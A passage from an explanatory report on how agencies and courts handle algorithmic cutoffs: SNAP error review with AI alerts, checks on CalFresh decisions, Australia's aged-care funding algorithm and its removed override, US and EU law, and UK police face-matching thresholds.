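A better way to reduce errors is to have an experienced worker recheck cases before the state pays. States can't afford to recheck every case, so they need a way to choose which ones. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing, using federal records of the errors auditors found in 48 states and Washington, DC.

In the first, a risk score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and reviewers search the same parts of each file, such as earned income. In the second, a language model reads every file and alerts reviewers to specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage a caseworker typed in. The third combines the two. Reviewers check the alerts first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the files without alerts.

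He trained the risk model on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested the three methods on 2024 records. Of the 49 jurisdictions, 27 started at 6 percent or more. The risk score alone brought 25 of them below 6 percent, AI alerts alone 19, and the combination 26. In the 25 jurisdictions where the risk score alone was enough, it typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time as the combination, although it took less in three.

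The alerts help some states more than others because they can catch only errors that show up in the file. An alert can catch a wage that a caseworker copied wrongly, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned. In California, the alerts brought the error rate below 6 percent with about a tenth of the staff time that the risk score needed. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above 6 percent after the alerts had caught all the errors they could.

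In this study, Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would catch 80 percent of the errors visible in a file and that 80 percent of its alerts would be right. No language model read a case file. He also assumed that a reviewer would need five minutes per alert and would correct 80 percent of the real errors. He assumed that searching one part of a file without an alert would take ten minutes and find any errors there half the time.

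These assumptions explain much of the cost advantage of checking alerts. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 alerts and correct nearly eight errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reviewer searching files instead would cover six parts of files in that hour and correct only 0.6 of an error, if one part in five contained an error (an invented rate).

Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, and in every test the combination was cheaper than the risk score alone in most of the places where both worked. But the number of places that alerts alone could bring below 6 percent ranged from 14 to 27, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect. The simulation is a good reason to run a trial, but a state shouldn't base its budget on it. It leaves out the cost of building the system, and its starting error rates are generally a few points lower than the official ones, which makes 6 percent easier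 to reach.

It also leaves out what happens to applicants. A false alert may take only five minutes of a reviewer's time, but if she responds by asking for another document, a family may wait longer for food. Because the state pays the penalty for a high error rate while the family bears the delay, a state that looked only at its own costs would probably ask for too many documents.

### Checking the reasons for a decision

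AI can also check the reasons an agency gives for a decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) built a system that does this for CalFresh, California's SNAP program, and describe it in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*.

OpenAI's o1, a language model, translated the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, such as one that an applicant is ineligible if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size. It then did the same with the agency's explanation. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, checked whether the explanation, the decision and the rules were consistent. If they weren't, it listed the rules involved in the conflict.

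Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried the system on 50 decisions from California's public register of appeals, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. In one, San Diego County had stopped a single person's benefits because wages of $728.11 and unemployment payments of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41, above the limit of $2,082. The county's explanation passed the solver's check for consistency with the rule.

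To create errors for the system to catch, the researchers reversed the outcome of every case and kept the explanation. San Diego's explanation then became, in effect, that the claimant was eligible because the income was too high. The solver gave the right answer on every case in four categories, in both original and reversed forms, and on 90 percent of those about student status. It was less reliable at identifying which rule was involved. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for citizenship and only 0.51 for income.

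Real letters seldom contradict themselves as openly as those with a reversed outcome. If San Diego had counted unemployment payments that had already stopped, its explanation would probably have passed the check unless the file contained the right figure. A Robodebt letter could also have passed, because Robodebt applied a genuine income test to a false income. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla make clear that a failed check means the justification is bad but doesn't show that the decision was wrong. An agency could still use such a system to catch letters that cite the wrong rule before sending them.

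### Eight levels of home care

The San Diego claimant could at least compare an income with a limit, but an older person in Australia who needs help at home faces a cutoff on a number she can't easily work out herself.

Since November 2025, the Support at Home programme has paid for services that help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm that follows fixed rules uses the answers to assign the applicant one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category.

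The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists the annual budgets from July 2026. The budget is $22,536.81 at level 3 and $30,468.51 at level 4, so a person just below the cutoff between them gets $7,931.70 less a year, or about $152 less a week, than a person just above it. The largest step is from level 7 to level 8, which adds $20,477.12 a year.

Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the algorithm:

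- what the person can and can't do, such as washing or walking unaided
- how well somebody is already meeting those needs
- "compounding factors", which make care more complicated for one person than for another with the same abilities and the same help.

Suppose two men struggle to shower and neither has anyone to help him. The first two layers treat them the same way. If one also has a condition that complicates his care, the third layer may raise his level.

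The government spelled out the first two layers in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force. The third layer consists of regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from past cases. In October 2025 an official wrote in an email that the Rules did not specify these equations, and that the department had taken the same approach with its algorithm for nursing-home funding. So the law contained part of the test for level 4, but not the weights that might decide a close case.

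The same official thought outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That may well be true of the mathematics, since a regression equation is much easier to follow than a neural network, but people still need to see the equation. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

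Reproducing a result is a sensible test of openness. An applicant who knows the answers her assessor entered should be able to use the published method to work out the same level and see which answer kept her out of the next level up.

### What the department tested

The department began a three-month trial of the tool in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It planned to use them to build the algorithm, and commissioned Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data independently.

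Some of the assessments produced little data. Fewer than 3 percent of participants (at most about 660 people) completed each of the scales for incontinence and for depression in old age. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because assessors use those scales only for people who meet certain criteria. Even so, equations based on a few hundred cases are likely to be less reliable than ones based on thousands. Few participants took the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

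Taylor Fry reviewed the data but not the model that the department was building from them. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining anyone's funding. It advised that such systems should run for a period with no direct effect on funding. Taylor Fry wrote that it was out of scope to assess whether this system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

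At that stage the department expected further testing to settle how far a human should keep the final say. The review left that question open, and two years later it was the one that mattered most. The review therefore can't support the decision to bind assessors to the result.

The department and its critics also disagree about whether the algorithm was trialled. Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site, reports that evidence at a Senate hearing showed nobody had trialled it before its introduction. The department points to the 22,000 assessments from 2023 and to more than 200,000 from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. These accounts can both be true, because the department tried out the questions on a large scale and used the answers to build and adjust a formula, which isn't the same as checking whether the finished formula put people at the right level. The Ombudsman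 noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need, and that nobody has studied how well the tool's assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. If that is right, the algorithm may imitate the experts well and still be a poor guide to need.

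The article also argues that the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound. They may, but errors in different tests can also partly cancel out. The effect depends on how the algorithm combines the tests, and it would matter most for people close to a cutoff.

### Taking away the override

The software had a button that let assessors override its result. In October 2025, shortly before the new programme began, the department drafted a message telling staff not to use the button to change someone's ongoing level of home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. Assessors could still use it to recommend a place in a nursing home or short-term help such as end-of-life care.

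The department's reason, according to its talking points, was that the Rules set the criteria for each level and didn't allow staff to recommend or approve a different level. There was no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although assessors could use culturally appropriate tests within the tool. The department also planned to monitor overrides from 1 November and, as part of managing its contracts with the organisations that employ the assessors, to raise with them any overrides that broke the guidance. Those contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO) about a possible audit.

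The department prepared an answer for staff who asked how they could trust the algorithm without their own clinical judgment. It said that the algorithm was based on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgment when they filled in the tool. Assessors therefore still have discretion. One who thinks a result is too low may be tempted to describe the next applicant as frailer than she is, which managers would find much harder to spot than an open override with a written reason.

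An applicant has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider her level, and staff have 42 days to ask for a mistake to be corrected. Aged Care Guide gives figures that appear to show how applicants' requests for review have ended. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, so they changed nearly six in ten of these 224 decisions. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. People who ask for a review usually have reason to think the decision is wrong, so the error rate across all assessments is probably much lower. But the share of changed decisions is high enough to justify checking a random sample of assessments.

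Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties soon signed an open letter asking for human oversight. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. In both cases, staff went along with a result they might have known was wrong. But the Robodebt calculation broke the law, whereas the aged-care algorithm seems to be what the Rules require.

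HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, describes a bill from the opposition senator Anne Ruston that would let assessors change a result if, in their clinical judgment, it was inaccurate. The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment.

The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports independent MP Monique Ryan's complaint that the department blames assessors for inappropriate results. Green warned that agencies might use human oversight to shift blame onto their staff. Australia's assessors may be in a worse position than the staff he described, because they can be blamed for results they have no power to change.

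### What the investigations found

In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and a proper right of review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

In the report, published on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and wrote that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". EconoTimes reports that the public information didn't adequately explain how an assessor's answers produced a result, and that the law didn't let assessors replace a result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate.

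The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into Robodebt. One was to provide a route to review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The investigation is strong evidence that applicants couldn't understand a result and that assessors couldn't change it. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people got the wrong level. It therefore can't show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than the assessors would have made, so supporters and opponents of an override are both guessing how many people an override would help.

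The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that the officials who approve each assessment could substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

A Senate committee went further in its November interim report. It wants Parliament to change the law immediately so that assessors can override the algorithm, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). It also wants a review of how much older people pay towards their services, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports.

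Yesil Science adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. Scoring can't be the only cause, though, because the national audit office reports that about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days, before the department required assessors to accept the tool's result. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool alongside long waits, higher prices and the structure of older people's fees. If Parliament only restored the override, many people would still wait a long time and struggle to afford their share of the cost.

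The government also expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has announced an independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities, which should reach Parliament in the first half of that year.

### The case for consistency

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. If assessors moved 10,000 people from level 3 to level 4, the extra cost would be about $79 million a year. That would pay for roughly 3,500 people at level 3, who would have to wait or go without unless the government added money.

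Overrides can also be uneven. One assessor may be stricter than another, and an articulate applicant with a determined daughter may do better than someone who lives alone and doesn't like to complain. The pattern was much worse in Kentucky, where judges overrode risk scores more harshly for Black defendants.

But the algorithm is consistent only in that it gives people with the same answers the same budget. If the questions miss something that makes one person's care much harder, two people with very different needs can give the same answers. The department can't tell from consistent results how often this happens, and it now collects assessors' reasons for overriding the algorithm only for a few kinds of recommendation.

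A limited budget also doesn't require a complete ban. The government could let assessors raise the level of, say, one applicant in fifty, or require a second clinician to agree. It could then predict the cost and set money aside. The route that opens in January may work roughly this way, depending on how officials interpret "exceptional".

### Wrong input, wrong measure, wrong line or no way out

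Suppose an assessor thinks that a woman at level 3 belongs at level 4. The assessor could be right for several reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

The input may be wrong. If somebody recorded that the woman can shower alone when she can't, correcting that answer will correct the level. Robodebt was a failure of this kind on a huge scale. Letting staff cancel individual debts would have helped some people, but asking employers for payroll records would have prevented most of the false debts.

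If all her answers are accurate, the tool may be measuring the wrong thing. It may leave out whatever makes her care so difficult, or give that too little weight. More careful interviews won't fix that. SNAP's error rate has the same weakness, because a state can lower its rate without helping any of the families it wrongly turned away.

The tool may also measure need well but set the threshold for level 4 too high. Many other people would then have the same complaint, and moving them up one at a time would favour those with the boldest assessors. Ministers would have to lower the threshold for everyone and fund the change, or explain why they won't.

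Finally, the cutoff may suit nearly everybody and still be wrong for her. Any rule simple enough to write down will misjudge some people. Those people need a reviewer who can depart from the algorithm's result. If the reviewer may check only whether staff entered the answers correctly, a woman with accurate answers will stay at level 3.

The independent review could find out which of these problems is most common by sending second assessors to a random sample of applicants without telling them the first result. If the second assessors often recorded different answers, the main problem would be the answers given to the algorithm. If they recorded the same answers but judged that most people near a cutoff needed the higher level, the cutoff would probably be too strict. If they disagreed with the algorithm in both directions, and mostly about people with one kind of condition, the algorithm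 would be measuring need badly. If they disagreed with it about only a few people who had little in common, an override would be the best remedy and would probably cost little.

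## When does the law treat an algorithm's cutoff as a rule or a decision?

An American who loses home care because of an algorithm's cutoff can challenge it in two ways. She can argue that the cutoff is a rule, which the agency should have made in public, or that its result in her case is a decision, which entitles her to reasons and a review. If a court agrees that the agency made a rule improperly, it can suspend the cutoff for everybody. If it agrees only that the agency owed her reasons and a review, she gets those, but the cutoff usually stays in force.

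### Numbers that need public comment

To make a rule, a US federal agency must generally publish a proposal, let anyone comment, respond to the important comments and explain the final version. Lawyers call this process notice and comment, and CMS used it to lower its rural network cutoff to 85 percent. The Administrative Procedure Act requires the process but exempts interpretations of existing law, nonbinding policy statements and rules about an agency's own procedures. It also exempts rules about public benefits, but Congress has separately required public rulemaking for Social Security and for changes to Medicare's main legal standards.

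An agency usually can't adopt a new numeric cutoff by calling it an interpretation of an existing regulation. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required enclosures for animals to be strong enough to contain them. In an internal memo, the agency told inspectors that dangerous animals needed a perimeter fence at least eight feet high, and inspectors cited an Indiana dealer in lions and tigers whose fence was six feet. A federal appeals court sided with the dealer because nobody could derive eight feet from "strong enough" by reasoning alone, since seven and a half or nine would have fit the regulation about as well. The agency had therefore made a new rule and should have asked for public comments. Many value-laden cutoffs seem open to the same objection.

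Courts also look at whether a number binds people in practice, whatever the agency calls it. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the Food and Drug Administration argued that its limit for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, was only guidance. Another appeals court disagreed, partly because the agency expected food producers to get exceptions if they exceeded the limit.

On this test, an agency has a good argument that a cutoff is only guidance if staff really can override it. The argument is much weaker if the agency forbids overrides, as Australia did after putting its home-care levels into rules with legal force. Agencies therefore have a reason to allow overrides on paper, so a court would need to know how often staff use them.

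### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Disabled people in Arkansas used a state version of these requirements to stop an algorithm that set their hours of care. According to a case summary by Midpage, a legal research service, nurses had used their own judgment for about 17 years to decide how many hours of help each person needed with tasks such as washing and eating, often up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into tiers with fixed hours and gave nurses no discretion.

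The people who sued said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That would be enough to take someone from 56 hours a week to about 32. Some described going without food or staying in soiled clothes.

The state had held a public rulemaking in late 2015, so the dispute was about whether its notice, which covered the merger of two care programmes, had told people enough. Seven people sued in January 2017, and within two weeks a judge stopped the state from reassessing them and cutting their hours under the new system. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November, ruling that the seven didn't have to go through the agency's own appeals before suing.

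In May 2018 the trial judge ruled that the notice had failed to explain the nature and significance of the new method. He barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone in the programme until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

That ruling applied to a programme of about 8,800 people, but it didn't last long. A legislative panel soon cleared new rules that would let the state use an algorithm again, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. Disabled people testified that the algorithm had left them with too few hours. The chairman said legislators had taken note, and no member objected. The trial judge then lifted his order, according to the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

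The ruling was about the notice and did not settle how many hours of care anyone needed. Under such a law, whoever chooses a cutoff has to announce it clearly and listen to objections, but can then adopt the same number. Still, people in Arkansas got the public hearing on the algorithm that they should have had before the state used it to cut their care.

### Software that organises an official's reasoning

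The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who can't work because of a disability. Examiners must make the initial decision using software called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. The software takes them through a five-step test set by regulation and produces the written explanation that judges later read.

Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that such a program can work as an unannounced rule. With version 9.0, the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could no longer use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00, a published agency rule, to direct a decision. It didn't change the regulation. Talbert, a data scientist, is most concerned about the effect in court. If the software has no place for a line of reasoning, the examiner can't record it, and a judge reading the file can't tell that the software is why it's missing.

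An agency could reply that eCAT only organises decisions that examiners make case by case. The software puts the steps in order and prompts for the findings the law requires, which sounds like procedure, and procedural rules are exempt. This argument has some merit. The agency described its change as preventing "inadvertent" use of the rule, so it may only have stopped examiners from making a legal mistake.

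Talbert answers that the constraint is fixed before anyone opens a case, applies to every claimant and can't be adjusted by the examiner. This reply works only if the law allowed the reasoning the software blocked. His stronger example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make. One study estimated that this halved releases.

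Talbert would require public comment only for major changes to systems that meet three conditions: officials use the system for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests; it limits the lines of reasoning that the law allows; and its output becomes part of the official record. He excludes minor adjustments to a cutoff, but it isn't clear that his test would cover a large adjustment that changed thousands of outcomes and left every line of reasoning open. If Allegheny County lowered its cutoff for investigation from 18 to 16, for example, many more families would fall under the protocol, though screeners could reason exactly as before. *Hoctor* offers a more direct argument against an unannounced number. Talbert is also proposing how courts should treat software like eCAT, and he cites no court that has treated it that way.

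### Idaho's disability budgets

The US Constitution forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits a person already receives as property. To decide how much process is due, a judge considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government.

In Idaho, about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities were in a programme that pays for care at home or in the community so they don't have to live in an institution. An assessor records each person's needs, and software converts them into an annual budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments.

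In July 2011 the state changed the starting amount, the factors and their weights. Many people's budgets fell, and their letters gave the new amount but no reason for the cut, according to Midpage's summary of a 2015 appeal. The appeals court held that the letters had to explain the cut in enough detail for people to contest it.

In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho examined the formula itself. The state had started with 3,512 people's records but built the formula from only 733, or about one in five. (The judge's figure of 66 percent unused seems to leave out the 1,300 records that the state discarded first.) Officials knew the formula needed recalibrating every year but hadn't done it. One manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the formula gave them. The state had also abolished a staff review of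 budgets, even though staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed.

The judge held that such an unreliable tool took away people's benefits arbitrarily and so violated due process. He ordered the state to produce a plan for improving the tool and testing it regularly. People could get a higher budget on appeal only if their "health and safety" required it, and the state had to define that phrase because no written definition existed. It also had to ensure that each person had competent help with their appeal, and let people use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence. People had been unable to prove scoring errors because the state had banned the booklet from hearings to protect its publisher's copyright.

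This goes further than a right to reasons, because a court examined how the state had built the formula. But the judge said he wasn't requiring perfection. He also refused to rule that a cut was unlawful just because it was made for budgetary reasons, and noted that every state benefit has budget limits. So Idaho could probably have chosen a less generous starting amount if its tool had measured needs reliably and its letters had explained the change. An official who sets such a number has to be able to show that the tool works, but due process doesn't determine how much the state should spend.

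A participant's budget does limit what she can buy. Idaho settled the case and chose a new assessment, whose publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, a magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with the state. By March 2025, almost three years after the court's deadline, Idaho still had no new tool, and the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the department in contempt in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025). Meanwhile, participants could keep their budgets from the earlier system if those were higher.

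### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. But in many systems, one company produces a risk score and another acts on it, and each can say that the other made the decision.

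After a lender turned her down, a woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. In its defence, it said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The EU's highest court rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a low score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The EU court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew so strongly on it. It also noted that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which would officially have decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

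Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, notes that it was far from obvious that a score could be a decision. In ordinary speech it usually isn't one, since a bank can know that a borrower has a 15 percent risk of default without having decided whether to lend. Jeffrey relied on this distinction when he argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. For the court, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what others do with it. If a bank refuses nearly everyone below a cutoff, it has no real decision left to make once it has the score.

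So the company that calculates a score can acquire legal duties because of a cutoff its customer chose. The company would be wise to find out how customers use its scores, and perhaps to restrict that use in its contracts. A bank might avoid making the score decisive by really considering other evidence about people below the cutoff. The court didn't say how often a bank must depart from the score. The judgment clearly applies to a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers, but it's unclear whether it applies to one that refuses 70.

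Wisconsin's Supreme Court drew a similar line when Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. According to the law professor Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision*, the court held that a risk score can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. He finds no general justification for one in the claims that it would make decisions more accurate, give people a say, produce better reasons or prevent wider harm. He would usually prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

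In Idaho, where the tool was unreliable, that might have helped more than putting a hurried official in charge of it. But good calibration can't determine where a cutoff should be.

### What an explanation must contain

A case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, settled what information people can request. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the agency, using an automated assessment, had rated her creditworthiness too low. The information the agency later gave her suggested her credit was very good.

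The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A court-appointed expert had wanted the agency to hand over its formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The judges thought neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be clear enough to count as an explanation, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

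This right could be very useful when applied to a cutoff. If an agency told a woman that one more year without a missed payment would have put her above the cutoff, she could check its records and see how close she had been. Giving that explanation requires knowing both the score and the cutoff, so a lender that sets the cutoff itself may need to explain its part. The right doesn't cover the reasons for the cutoff, so she could learn that she missed it by two points without learning how the company weighed lost customers against unpaid bills.

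Under the same judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access automatically whenever a trade secret is involved. Idaho's participants needed more than a short explanation, because they had to find specific scoring errors and prove them at a hearing. European applicants have a separate right to see the personal data that a company used.

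### Denials that need a doctor

Medicare Advantage insurers use software to predict, for example, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Since 2024, CMS has required these insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary from the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Its guidance lets them use an algorithm as an aid, but not base coverage on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances.

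If the software predicts that a patient will need 17 days of care, the insurer can't stop paying on day 18 for that reason alone. It has to look at the patient's condition at the time, and a doctor or another suitably qualified professional must review the case before the insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary. The patient can appeal.

California has a similar law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It requires an insurer's AI to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and not rely solely on group data. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. State regulators can inspect the system.

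Under either law, an insurer could still automatically approve every request that scored above some cutoff and send the rest to a doctor. In effect, lawmakers have treated a wrong denial as worse than a wrong approval, though they haven't said how much worse. An insurer can use a cutoff to sort requests, but not as the reason for refusing one. How much that protects patients depends on whether the doctor has as much time to read the file as Allegheny's screeners had.

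### The EU AI Act and US federal guidance

The EU's AI Act covers a system from its design onwards. The systems it classes as high-risk include those that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and most of those that assess people's credit. Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, test for accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee and override it. They must also document their main design choices and the reasons for them, which should include the reasons for any built-in cutoff. Public bodies must assess how such a system will affect people's rights before they use it.

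Most of these duties don't apply yet, although the GDPR already does. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, and systems for benefits and credit now have until December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the delay for high-risk uses the most significant change. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the amendments also banned more practices and clarified which systems the Act covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028.

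The AI Act isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably doesn't cover a program that compares a carer's earnings with the £204 cutoff, or one like Robodebt's. Where the Act does apply, the developer records the reasons for a cutoff in technical files for regulators, which the people affected have no general right to read.

Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, AI used by American federal agencies is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This test is close to the one the European court applied to SCHUFA. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to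 comply or stop using the system, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

Under that memorandum, an official who picks a cutoff should have evidence of how it performs, but needn't invite public comment on the number itself. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies like those in Idaho and Arkansas, and because it is an internal government instruction, people affected by a system generally can't sue to enforce it.

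| Source of law | What it reaches | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| US notice-and-comment law, federal and state | The number | A court suspends the rule until the agency adopts it properly |
| US due process (*K.W. v. Armstrong*) | Both, though not how generous the number is | Reasons, a fair appeal, and testing of the tool |
| GDPR (SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet Austria) | Its application | An explanation, human review and a chance to contest the result |
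| Medicare Advantage coverage rule | Its application | Individual review before a denial, and an appeal |
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Its application | A doctor or other licensed professional decides, and the state can inspect and penalise insurers |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Both, if the system counts as AI | Regulators can order changes or impose fines |
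| US federal memorandum of April 2025 | Mainly its application | The agency must fix the system, stop using it or obtain a waiver |

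## How have regulators and auditors examined the choice of a cutoff?

Courts usually examine a cutoff only after somebody sues, but regulators and auditors can examine one without a lawsuit. They can check who had the authority to set the number, the reason given for it, how many mistakes it produces, whether staff and software apply it correctly, and what people near the cutoff can do about a wrong result.

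The clearest case is the face-matching software that British police use. Scientists tested it at five cutoffs. Police chiefs raised the cutoff in use, then lowered it a month later.

### How a match cutoff works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken when police detained them, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera still, can search the database for the face. The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and lists the best matches, leaving out any that score below the cutoff. A trained operator looks through the list and passes any likely match to the investigating officer. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

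A similarity score of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80 percent chance that two faces belong to the same person, and the same score may mean something quite different on another company's software. People therefore need test results to work out how much weight a cutoff gives to false matches relative to missed ones. With a calibrated risk score, they could work out the relative weight of the two errors from the cutoff alone.

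In a false negative, the suspect is in the database but scores too low to appear. In a false positive, the suspect isn't in the database and the software lists somebody else who looks a bit like the suspect. Police photographed that person after an earlier arrest, but he has nothing to do with this crime.

### Tests at five cutoffs

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how scientists photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. They put one picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly by sex and between Asian, Black and white people. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the collection and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture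 they had left out.

With no cutoff, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of wrong faces whenever the right person is not in the database.

| Cutoff | Right person found | Wrong person listed: everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
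| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and half the suspects are in the database (an invented share). If police lower the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.80, they find 8 more suspects, but about 13 more searches list only wrong people. If they lower it again to 0.75, they find two or three more suspects, but another 52 searches list only wrong people, or about 21 for each extra suspect. Someone who would accept ten such searches to identify one more suspect should therefore stop at 0.80, while someone who would accept 30 should go on to 0.75.

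At a cutoff of 0.80, the software listed a wrong person in 5.5 percent of searches for Black people who weren't in the collection, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. The false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. That multiple is unreliable because the white women's rate probably comes from a single false positive, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

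Lowering the cutoff to 0.70 reduces this multiple to about five, but it widens the gap between Black and white women's rates from 10 percentage points to 57. Moon and Guha's example of the homeless shelters also shows that a ratio alone can mislead.

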